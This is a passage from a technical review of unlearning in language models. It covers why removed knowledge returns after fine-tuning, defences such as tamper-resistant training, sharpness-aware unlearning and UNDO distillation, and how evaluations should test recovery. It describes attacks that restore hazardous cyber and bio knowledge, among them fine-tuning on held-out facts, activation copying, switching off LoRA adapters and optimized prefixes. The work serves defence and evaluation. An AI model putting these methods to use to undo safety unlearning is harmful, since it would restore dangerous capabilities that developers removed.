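They also argue that dominant components encode features that many texts share, such as topic and sentence structure, so gradients from different examples add up. Minor components are supposed to encode what is specific to one text, so their gradients largely cancel. This would explain why training on some forgotten facts helps recover others.

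The derivation has two weak points. It treats RMU's training target as a small source of noise, but RMU deliberately uses a large vector. It also assumes that relearning pulls the activations back towards their original values. The formula can therefore explain why some changes reverse faster than others, but not why fine-tuning on one set of facts restores correct answers about another.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the account by intervention. If changes to dominant components are the fragile ones, a method that ignores those components should forget more durably. Before computing the unlearning loss, they removed from each activation its part along the average activation and the top components, which directs the training towards the rest. As a control, they removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead. They then ran Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts test. Accuracy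 here is the average probability of the correct option, in percent, so guessing still gives 25:

| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Middle | 19.6 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Random | 19.9 | 37.6 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

Removing the top directions gave the lowest accuracy after the attack, as the account predicts. Xiao and colleagues emphasize how much the attack raised accuracy. In cybersecurity, the rise was about three times as large for the controls, which had other directions removed. But the controls started below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so part of their rise only brought them up to that level. Measured from 25%, the gain was 6.6 points with the top directions removed and about 12 points for the controls.

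All three rows also include a technique called CIR, which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. Without CIR, keeping the loss away from dominant components did little to stop hazardous knowledge from returning. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning fell only from 54.6% to 53.9% for RMU and from 55.8% to 52.0% for MLP Breaking.

In a harder test, the attacker had the original model and trained the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity facts rose from 25.2% to 58.6% when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% when it had been unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR and the top directions removed. The attack could copy the original activations on the facts used in training, but in the MLP Breaking model this carried over very little to the held-out facts.

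### Nearness and sharpness

Unlearning often leaves the weights close to their original values, which is why rounding them can erase the change. In Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers, the methods that moved the weights furthest resisted relearning best. Closeness explains why a small change to the weights can restore the knowledge, but a small change in a random direction wouldn't restore it. The shape of the loss could explain why relearning moves the weights in the right direction.

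In one version of this idea, any small change to the weights, not just the rounding Wang and colleagues describe, would push the model out of a narrow, sharp region of the forgetting loss. If so, *sharpness-aware minimization*, which trains a model to keep its behaviour when the weights shift slightly, should help. It sometimes did in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered accuracy after relearning in cybersecurity from 37.2% to 28.5%, below the 31.6% of their own method. In biology it raised accuracy from 29.7% to 31.4%, and it made no difference to gradient ascent in cybersecurity. Their table also gives MLP Breaking with this technique the same five figures for cybersecurity as for historical dates, which looks like a copying error. These results don't settle whether the sharp-region account is correct.

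Another version concerns the attacker's loss. Gradient descent moves fastest where the loss curves most steeply. If unlearning displaced the weights by $e(0)$ along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, and relearning uses step size $\eta$, the displacement left after $T$ steps is

$$e(T) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{T}\,e(0).$$

Xiao and colleagues use this formula to explain why CIR works. In a simple linear layer, the curvature is approximately the strength of the incoming activations along one direction multiplied by the strength of the gradients along another, so weights that act on dominant components tend to lie in directions of high curvature. On this reading, dominant components and curvature largely describe the same effect, while the idea of a sharp forgetting region is a separate hypothesis.

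### Networks whose knowledge can be read directly

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* checks these explanations in two-layer networks. The researchers trained the networks to recognize logical formulas such as "A and B and C and D, or E and F and G and H", where each group of variables joined by "and" is a clause. In the first layer, some neurons detect a clause through large positive weights on its variables, and others suppress false alarms. The weights show which clauses the network has learned, so each clause can stand for a concept.

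The researchers erased a clause by gradient ascent, the task-vector method or distillation. In distillation, a new network with random starting weights learns to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They set each method so that the network failed to detect the erased clause but still detected the others, then fine-tuned the network for up to 60 steps. The table gives the median number of steps until the network again detected the clause in 80% of cases. Distance is the cosine distance between the detecting neurons' weights for the clause before and after erasure, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions.

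| Method | Distance | Erased clause only | All clauses | Other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 17 | never | never |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had left the clause almost intact in the weights, even though the networks no longer responded to it. Closeness to the original weights therefore separates these two methods, which were easy to reverse, from the one that wasn't. But it doesn't fully explain how easily each method was reversed. Gradient ascent left the weights closest to the original, yet training on other clauses undid it more slowly and less often than it undid the task-vector method.

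Training on the other clauses restored the erased clause more readily when the clauses shared variables. The share of gradient-ascent runs that never recovered fell from 54% to 17%, and for the task-vector method it fell to zero. This agrees with Xiao and colleagues' view that fine-tuning first restores what different examples share, although the study didn't measure principal components.

The researchers also tested whether the weights drifted back by chance. For each neuron and clause, they split the movement during fine-tuning into a part along the line of the earlier erasure and a part at right angles to it. When the model was trained on unrelated clauses after task-vector erasure, the movement was on average 96% to 100% along that line. Random movement would average about 42% for a clause of four variables and 29% for one of eight, so chance is a poor explanation.

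The high percentages don't quite prove that training retraces the erasure. The measure is the same whether the weights move back towards their original values or further away, though the return of the clause suggests that most of the movement was towards the original values. The variables within a clause also play interchangeable roles, so any training tends to raise or lower their weights together, which would put most movements on the same line.

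The column for all clauses is easier to interpret, because every network there received the same kind of data, including examples of the erased clause. Networks unlearned by gradient ascent detected the clause again after 9 steps, but the distilled networks did not detect it within 60 steps. The new data alone was evidently not enough to teach the clause in that time, so the fast recovery depended on what gradient ascent had left in the weights.

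## Methods built to resist recovery and how they fared

Anyone with a model's weights and enough text on a subject can teach the model that subject, whether or not it ever knew it, so no unlearning method can make relearning impossible. At best, a method can make the unlearned model learn the forgotten material as slowly as a reference model that was never trained on it. A weaker method may still delay an attacker, but the delay can disappear if the attacker trains for longer or at a higher learning rate.

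### Rehearsing the attack during unlearning

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) makes fine-tuning attacks part of the unlearning process. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, describe it as a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model for how it will respond to later training. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how much knowledge came back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack $A$, the objective has the form

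$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{forget}}(A(\theta))\big] + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates. TAR's developers reported that the method withstood most attacks but that a few recovered everything, according to *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). In Che and colleagues' comparison, tampering recovered only 19% of the lost accuracy, but the model could barely write. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem. In the time they spent on TAR, they found no settings that kept reasonable performance on the tasks the model was meant to retain.

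Latent adversarial training simulates an attacker who shifts the model's activations instead of its weights. This takes less computation than running a fine-tuning attack in every round of training. In Che and colleagues' comparison, the best tampering attack recovered more knowledge from a model trained with RMU and latent adversarial training than from one trained with RMU alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, try to make this kind of training more stable. Their simulated attacker adds a shift $\delta$ to the activations $h$ of one layer on forget-set text, and the developer trains the model against the most damaging shift of limited size:

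$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; L_{\text{unlearn}}(h+\delta;\,\theta)$$

Introducing the attacker early in unlearning can wreck the model, which is already changing quickly. Li and colleagues therefore leave the attacker out for a fixed number of steps, then use it only when the gradient of the unlearning loss is small, a rule they call *gating*. They add a further penalty when the forget and retain losses would pull the weights in conflicting directions.

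They treat a small gradient as a sign that the model has reached a flat region of the loss. But the gradient is also small at the bottom of a narrow dip, where a slight change to the weights could undo the forgetting. A small gradient therefore shows that training has settled, which is useful for stability, but not that the forgetting is robust.

The gated method scores well on ordinary tests. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 44.0% to 25.3%, about chance level, while MMLU accuracy barely changed (58.1% to 58.3%). Latent adversarial training reached 26.4% on the same WMDP test but lowered MMLU accuracy to 55.9%. On TOFU, latent adversarial training reduced model utility from 0.59 to 0.41, while the gated method left it at 0.59.

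These scores are less impressive when compared with the reference model's. On a TOFU measure of how much a model still remembers, the gated model scored 0.01, so it gets less of the wording right than the reference model, which scored 0.29 without ever seeing the fictional authors. The paper gives TOFU's forget quality on a logarithmic scale, where the reference model scores 0 and the gated model −9.43. Meeting the usual threshold of 0.05 would require a score of about −3 or higher, so a statistical test can still easily tell the two models apart.

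Li and colleagues report that their method also resists adversarial recovery better than existing ones. However, its training covers only shifts at a single layer, and fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Che and colleagues' result for RMU suggests that protection against single-layer shifts doesn't necessarily extend to fine-tuning.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning, step by step

Fan and colleagues used NPO to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model for one pass over 20, 40 or 60 forget-set samples. The model began to give harmful answers again. To counter this, they use sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the forget loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

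They write relearning as a change $\delta$ to the weights and let a simulated attacker choose the worst change up to a length $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The inner step finds the attacker's move. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst move goes directly uphill for the full length allowed:

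$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert}$$

In the outer step, the developer computes the gradient of the forget loss again, this time at the shifted weights $\theta+\delta^*$, and uses it to update the original weights $\theta$. The gradient of the retain loss comes from the original weights as before. With step size $\eta$, the full update is

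$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\big[\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*)+\lambda\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big].$$

The model thus learns to forget as if an attacker had already updated its weights by one step. The extra computation is a second gradient calculation for the forget loss.

An approximation shows what this training rewards. For a small $\rho$,

$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*) \approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert.$$

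The second term penalizes steep slopes. Its gradient is $\rho H v$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the forget loss and $v$ is the uphill direction. Training therefore also favours places where the slope doesn't increase quickly as the weights move uphill.

A single-weight example shows why this should slow relearning. Let $z$ be the weight's distance from the value where forgetting is most complete, and let the forget loss be $\tfrac12 a z^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. An attacker who climbs this loss with step size $s$ multiplies $z$ by $1+sa$ at every step. With $s=0.01$, the distance doubles at each step if $a=100$ but grows by only 1% if $a=1$. After ten steps, the distance has grown by a factor of 1,024 in the sharp valley ($a=100$) and about 1.1 in the flat one ($a=1$).

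In the same example, the attacker in the flat valley can also reach 1,024 times the starting distance by training for about 700 steps, or in ten steps by raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 1. Flatness slows an attacker who has a fixed number of steps and a fixed learning rate, but a real attacker can change both.

The distance $\rho$ is also very short compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 and note that the original work on sharpness-aware minimization recommends 0.01. $\rho$ measures the length of the change across all the weights together. An AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move each weight by about 0.00001. In a model with seven billion weights, the total length would be $0.00001\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx 0.84$, more than 80 times the recommended $\rho$. Few such steps would go in the worst direction, but even one can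 take the model far outside the region covered in training, where the defence works only if the loss happens to stay flat.

Fan and colleagues also assume that the attacker's loss is the exact opposite of the forget loss. This is true when the developer unlearns by gradient ascent and the attacker trains normally on the same text. It isn't true for NPO, whose gradient shrinks as an answer becomes improbable, so the NPO loss can be almost flat where the attacker's loss is still steep.

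Even so, Fan and colleagues report that the method consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE. Other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, such as penalizing large gradients directly, adding random noise, or averaging weights from different points in training. The smoothed models also resisted adversarial prompts better, although they had not been trained against them.

Independent tests are less favourable. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, adding sharpness-aware minimization helped in cybersecurity but not in biology. Lee and colleagues tested this method on small language models with attacks of 40 and 500 steps, and its protection was significantly weaker against the 500-step attack. RepNoise also weakened under stronger attack in Che and colleagues' comparison of methods, as one would expect if such defences mainly delay recovery.

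Invariance-based unlearning (ILU) aims to keep knowledge from returning during ordinary fine-tuning. During unlearning, it penalizes the model if training on another task would produce large gradients on its weights. The method is meant for accidental recovery, for example when a customer adapts a model to new work and unintentionally restores forgotten knowledge. Training directly on the forgotten subject produces different gradients, so the two kinds of fine-tuning need separate tests.

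### BLADE before and after relearning

BLADE, a method from August 2026, shows how little ordinary scores can reveal about relearning. It measures forgetting by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens. If $H(p_t)$ is the entropy at token $t$ and $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;0.7\log V-H(p_t)\big).$$

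BLADE sets the loss for a token to zero once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum. Before each forgetting step, it also repairs the model with a few steps of training on the retain set. If the retain loss exceeds a limit, BLADE gives that loss more weight and reduces the weight only slowly afterwards. It changes only the LoRA matrices.

*BLADE* reports a composite TOFU score that combines utility with how little the model reveals about the forgotten authors. To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model on the forget set for one pass and measured the fall in this score. They compared BLADE with PDU, another method that caps the retain loss.

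| Method | Composite before, 1-billion model | Composite before, 3-billion model | Average fall after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 0.800 to 0.808 | 0.836 to 0.846 | 69% |
| PDU | 0.690 to 0.797 | 0.742 to 0.857 | 61% |

BLADE's average before the attack was about 0.82, so a 69% fall leaves about 0.25. If utility stayed near 0.6, a composite of 0.25 would mean the model gave the forgotten answers a probability of about 0.8 and reproduced their wording with about 0.8 overlap. On average, BLADE started ahead of PDU and finished slightly behind it, though each relearning result comes from a single run.

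The 69% shows that the high score didn't predict how the model would respond to one pass of fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how much knowledge BLADE had left in the weights, because the attacker trained on the answers themselves.

The composite score also rewards a model for forgetting more than a reference model would. The one-billion-parameter reference model scored only 0.655 to 0.677 because it still gave the correct answers a probability of 0.12 to 0.17. BLADE lowered that probability to 0.015 or less, but it sometimes responds to forgotten questions with strings of meaningless tokens. The researchers argue that an obviously useless reply is safer than a plausible falsehood when the subject is private or hazardous. Such replies are a reasonable choice for a product, but they make the model easy to distinguish from one never trained on the data.

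The researchers attribute the weakness to BLADE moving the weights only far enough to remove the forgotten text from the model's outputs. The clamp at 70% fits this explanation. Removing it lowered the score for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter part of MUSE from 0.658 to 0.604, so stopping early protects utility, but it also means that nothing pushes the model further once its answers look forgotten. The researchers suggest adding a simulated attacker or using two entropy thresholds, one for tokens closely tied to retained knowledge and another for the rest.

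If the developer distributes BLADE's LoRA matrices separately, an attacker could undo the unlearning more simply by switching them off, which restores the original model without any training. The paper lists this reversibility as an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to correct. Merging the matrices into the main weights would remove the option of switching them off.

BLADE did much better against attackers who can only send text. On the smaller model, two adversarial prompt templates succeeded 2% to 3% of the time against BLADE, compared with 50% or more against SimNPO. Shankar and colleagues argue that suppressing a model's behaviour is enough to stop it from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten. By that standard, BLADE could suit a hosted model that must not reproduce a novel, but would be a poor choice for removing dangerous knowledge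 from a model that people can download.

### Why copying outputs can leave knowledge behind

Lee and colleagues tested what happens when unlearning is perfect, judged by a model's outputs alone. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and chose Korean as the knowledge to remove. They trained a reference model on only the English text. They then trained the original model to copy the reference model's predictions in both languages until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a second model, starting from random weights, to copy the same predictions.

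All three models now behaved almost identically, but during 500 steps of training on Korean, the original model that had learned to copy the reference model picked up the language much faster than the reference model did. The copy that had started from random weights learned at about the reference model's speed. The result was the same with a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

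This happens because many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Training a network to match another model's outputs stops changing its weights once the outputs match. A network already trained on Korean can therefore stop predicting Korean well while most of what it learned stays in the weights, and further training can restore the ability. A network that starts from random weights has no earlier Korean training to recover. It is given Korean text during the copying, but it learns to reproduce the predictions of a model that doesn't predict Korean well.

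When an evaluation compares an unlearned model's outputs with a reference model's, as TOFU's forget quality does, even a perfect match wouldn't show that the knowledge is gone.

A developer usually has no reference model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt as teachers. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on forget-set text. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized network of the same design. Every distilled model relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some came close to the reference model. The result was similar in the small logical networks described earlier, where the clauses that distillation had left out were the slowest to return.

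Distillation works less well with a poor teacher. In arithmetic, the original model answered about 87% of both the wanted and the unwanted problems correctly. RMU lowered accuracy to 6.8% on the unwanted problems, but also to 62% on the wanted ones. With MaxEnt, accuracy was 1.3% on the unwanted problems and 80% on the wanted ones. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less than the other students did, but more than the RMU model itself.

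The attacks were fairly thorough. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001 and reported the best result for the attacker at each point in training, which answers the objection that a different learning rate would have broken the defence. The number of steps is less of a concern here than for the other methods, because a distilled model that learns no faster than the reference model has no advantage that a longer attack would reveal. But the Korean attack used only about 8 million tokens, less than 1% of the original Korean training text, so differences could still appear with more training.

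### Paying for resistance with computation

Training a new network from scratch is what unlearning was supposed to avoid. Lee and colleagues reduce the cost with a method they call UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it. They shrink its weights $\theta_u$, add random noise $N$, and then train the damaged model to copy the undamaged one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

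The model is unchanged at $\alpha=0$ and becomes a new network with random weights at $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1$. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the strength used to initialize a new network.

To compare settings, they measured how much of the gap between ordinary unlearning and the reference model UNDO closed:

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{reference}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

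where $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. A value of 1 means that the model resisted relearning as well as the reference model did. Robustness rose with $\alpha$, and so did the training needed to repair the model. In the language task the increase was roughly steady, with some benefit already at $\alpha=0.2$. In arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful only from about 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, so most of the effect seems to come from damaging the whole network, however one does it.

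At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model's resistance using 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain. That is a modest saving, and the figure excludes the computation used to train the original model. UNDO's larger advantage is that it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while retraining on filtered text requires a label for every document.

The results were weaker on a model that Lee and colleagues had not pretrained themselves. They used UNDO to remove WMDP knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no added noise, and attacked the resulting model in seven ways. UNDO consistently slowed relearning compared with its MaxEnt and RMU teachers. But it lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 4.88%, and it balanced resistance and utility about as well as other robust methods, including sharpness-aware unlearning.

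Stronger damage might have removed more of the knowledge, but the model couldn't recover from it:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The model did no better than chance at $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that worked well in the smaller experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion used to train Gemma-2-2B. At the same $\alpha$, the language model had needed about 35% of its pretraining text to recover and the arithmetic model about 20%. The same shares of Gemma's training data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. Nobody has shown that distillation on that scale would remove hazardous knowledge while preserving the rest.

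Three of the attacks used UNDO's idea by shrinking all the weights by 5% before relearning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to these than to the other attacks. A method can therefore withstand fine-tuning at several learning rates and still fail when the attacker first changes the weights in another way.

Lee and colleagues expect large developers to have the computing power and original training data that their own study lacked. They also point out that companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so unlearning the teacher first would add little to the cost. This would protect only the distilled model, because the teacher would still contain the hidden knowledge. The company would have to keep the teacher's weights private.

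## How an evaluation should test for recovery

BLADE's TOFU score and UCE's resistance to fine-tuning would each have misled a developer who ran no other test.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that earlier studies had relied on limited, improvised tests. In 2026, Shankar and colleagues still saw no common standard for testing, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. But the experiments on recovery support a fairly definite procedure.

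### Start from the claim

A developer who says a model has forgotten something may mean that users can't get the knowledge out, or that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The second claim is much stronger and needs harder tests. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, notes that most unlearning papers don't specify what kind of attacker their method should withstand.

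| Claim | Attacker's access | Attacks to run |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't get the knowledge out | Text input | Rephrased questions, other languages, long conversations, repeated sampling, adversarial prompts |
| Customers can't restore it by fine-tuning | Fine-tuning service | All of the above, plus fine-tuning on any data the service would accept |
| The knowledge is gone from the weights | Weights | All of the above, plus unrestricted fine-tuning, direction removal, pruning and quantization |

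Whatever the claim, the evaluator should test the model in the form people will use. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers often compress large models before deployment. The effect of quantization varied so much between studies that a developer who plans to serve a 4-bit model has to test that version. The survey also cites evidence that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others, so the test should cover the languages users write in.

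### What TOFU, WMDP and MUSE miss

Thaker and colleagues examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% measured success with one set of questions about forgotten material and another about retained material. The TOFU or WMDP benchmark was used in 31% of the papers.

Thaker and colleagues got a nearly perfect result on TOFU without changing the model. Their filter replaced the answer with a refusal whenever the question or answer contained a forgotten author's name. It blocked every question about a forgotten author in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, and it never blocked a question about a retained author. The filter works because TOFU's questions or answers almost always contain the author's full name. Someone asking about a real person might identify them without using their full name.

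Each TOFU question also concerns only one author. Thaker and colleagues combined a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author in a single prompt. A reference model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to refuse refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten material, let both through and answered both correctly. Over the whole test, refusal training and ECO did much worse on retained questions when they were paired with forgotten ones. Gradient ascent scored about the same with or without the pairing, but its score was lower to begin with.

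For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues edited the general-knowledge questions that check a model's utility, replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer was still there, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did better than before. The RMU model fell nearly to chance, presumably because the virus's name triggered the disturbance that RMU had built in. A utility test that never mentions the forgotten subject would miss this damage.

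An early version of ECO did well on WMDP partly because the testing software puts the topic in front of every question. The names of retained topics often contained the word "college", and ECO's classifier had learned to use that word to sort questions. Without the topic in front, the classifier sorted only 37% of the questions correctly.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that a model can pass MUSE's privacy test and then fail it after quantization, which adds no knowledge. Fan and colleagues object more generally to multiple-choice accuracy, which often overstates success because it ignores a model's free-form answers.

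An evaluation should include questions that require free-form answers and questions that mix forgotten and retained material. It should also include some questions that nobody used while developing the unlearning method.

### Choosing a measure

To test the measures themselves, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of TOFU authors and 30 others on similar text without those authors. A measure's *faithfulness* is the chance that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

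They then applied the measures to about 400 unlearned models before and after stress tests. They left out models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, and models that hadn't forgotten enough by the measure in question. For relearning, they trained the unlearned and reference models on the forget set and compared how much each score rose:

$$R = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\text{rise in the reference model}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}}\right)$$

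If the reference model gains 0.1 and the unlearned model gains 0.2, $R$ is 0.5. A low value means that models passed the measure even though their knowledge came back quickly. The quantization score in the table is also low if models passed the measure with their knowledge apparently removed but seemed to regain it at 4 bits.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
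| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Privacy test (MinK) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less of an answer to complete the rest. Truth ratio compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. MinK is the privacy test based on a text's least likely tokens. Extraction strength had the best overall score, but no measure in the table scored well enough on relearning to replace an attack. *Open-MMUnlearning* similarly checks measures for models that take both images and text.

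Separate scores for forgetting, privacy and utility are more informative than one combined score. Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods by the harmonic mean of the three. The reference model got only 0.58, because it still gives some right answers by chance, which lowered its forgetting score to 0.31. SimNPO came first among the unlearning methods with 0.53, but Dorna and colleagues warn that other ranking schemes produce very different orders.

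### Keeping the attack from supplying the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU and had never learned about these authors, yet its accuracy on other questions from the set improved significantly.

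Feng and colleagues blame hidden correlations in TOFU, but practice with the question format could have the same effect. With ten questions per author, some test questions may also concern authors who appear in the training questions. When Hu and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues asked for free-text answers, models that had never learned the authors produced none of the missing titles or names, so multiple choice seems more prone to this problem.

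The evaluator needs a control. If a reference model exists, it should go through the same fine-tuning as the unlearned model. If none exists, as with most knowledge from pretraining, the best substitute is a held-out-facts test in which the original model also gets that fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues raise a similar doubt about optimized prefixes. Łucki and colleagues used prefixes of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each prefix can encode $100\times\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500$ bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes roughly 1,430 bits, so a prefix could in principle contain them. That doesn't mean it does, since the search used fewer than ten questions and had no access to the answers to the others.

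In a more worrying experiment of their own, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test, then used seven questions to optimize a prefix on that copy. The prefix raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have contained some answers or pushed the model towards a shortcut, such as picking the longest option. Trying the same prefix on the model before unlearning would show how much of a gain has nothing to do with unlearning.

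The *adversarial compression ratio* limits what a prompt can supply by comparing lengths. For a text $y$, it is

$$\text{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

where $x^*$ is the shortest prompt that makes the model output $y$, and $|\cdot|$ counts tokens. Above 1, the model outputs more tokens than the attacker put in. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which this ratio didn't change for Harry Potter material after unlearning. Predictable text also has a high ratio, so a reference model is useful here too. The method only works with ordinary tokens, not with optimized input vectors.

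### Searching for the strongest attack

A defence can look strong because it was tested only against weak attacks. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of defences against tampering. The developers of these defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent testers found that the best ones withstood only several hundred.

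TamperBench is a toolkit that standardizes the attacks, the search for their best settings, and the scoring. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmless or harmful data, and the ninth changes the model's internal vectors. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tries 40 settings. TamperBench then reports the setting that produced the most harmful answers while lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, by no more than 10%. An automatic grader rates the answers from 0 to 1 by whether they comply with the request and how specific and convincing they are.

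The limit on lost utility exists because an attacker gains little from a broken model. Without this limit, one search reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. An evaluator should therefore check utility after unlearning and again after the attack.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and every one scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under its worst attack. The test measures whether models still refuse harmful requests, not whether they regain lost knowledge, so the result isn't evidence about unlearning. The researchers say the toolkit could also evaluate models that lack the knowledge, but they don't pursue this.

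Their results do show why the search has to be thorough. When they weakened an attack to at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful examples in the data, a tuned version of a defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the same comparison scored at least 0.82.

Relearning tests of an unlearned model should cover a range of learning rates, numbers of steps and kinds of training text. Feng and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using scientific papers. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when they were in the same format as the unlearning data. An evaluator who tries only one format may miss the one that needs fewer examples.

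The evaluator should also identify how the method hides knowledge and design at least one attack that targets that mechanism. Direction removal is the natural choice for a method that shifts activations. If the unlearning is stored in separate LoRA matrices, the evaluator can switch them off.

### Reporting recovery against the attack budget

A single score after one attack depends on when the attacker stopped. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a curve instead. The attacker fine-tunes on 40 of 400 forgotten examples for 64 steps, and the researchers test the model after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps. If $p_t$ is the average probability of the forgotten answers at test $t$, $p_0$ its value after unlearning and $p_{\text{orig}}$ its value in the original model, the height of the curve is

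$$y_t = \frac{p_t-p_0}{p_{\text{orig}}-p_0}.$$

The recovered share is calculated from probabilities, and the average height of the curve summarizes the attack. Because the gaps between tests double, the first step counts as much as the last 32 combined, so methods that delay recovery score better even if the knowledge eventually returns. The test set also includes the 40 training examples, so the result partly reflects what those examples taught the model.

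The paper repeats the comparison with three random seeds. SimNPO averaged 0.310, 0.352 and 0.324, and SimNPO with the paper's addition averaged 0.241, 0.218 and 0.224. The two sets of averages don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. But all the attacks used the same learning rate, and a different one might reduce the difference.

Attacking a defence at a wide range of budgets also tests it better than a theoretical bound that rests on rough constants. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) derives such a bound for its own method but finds it conservative, so it relies on attacks at seven budgets from 1 to 100. Its method's word-overlap score stayed at or below 0.33 at every budget, while the scores of other methods rose towards full recovery.

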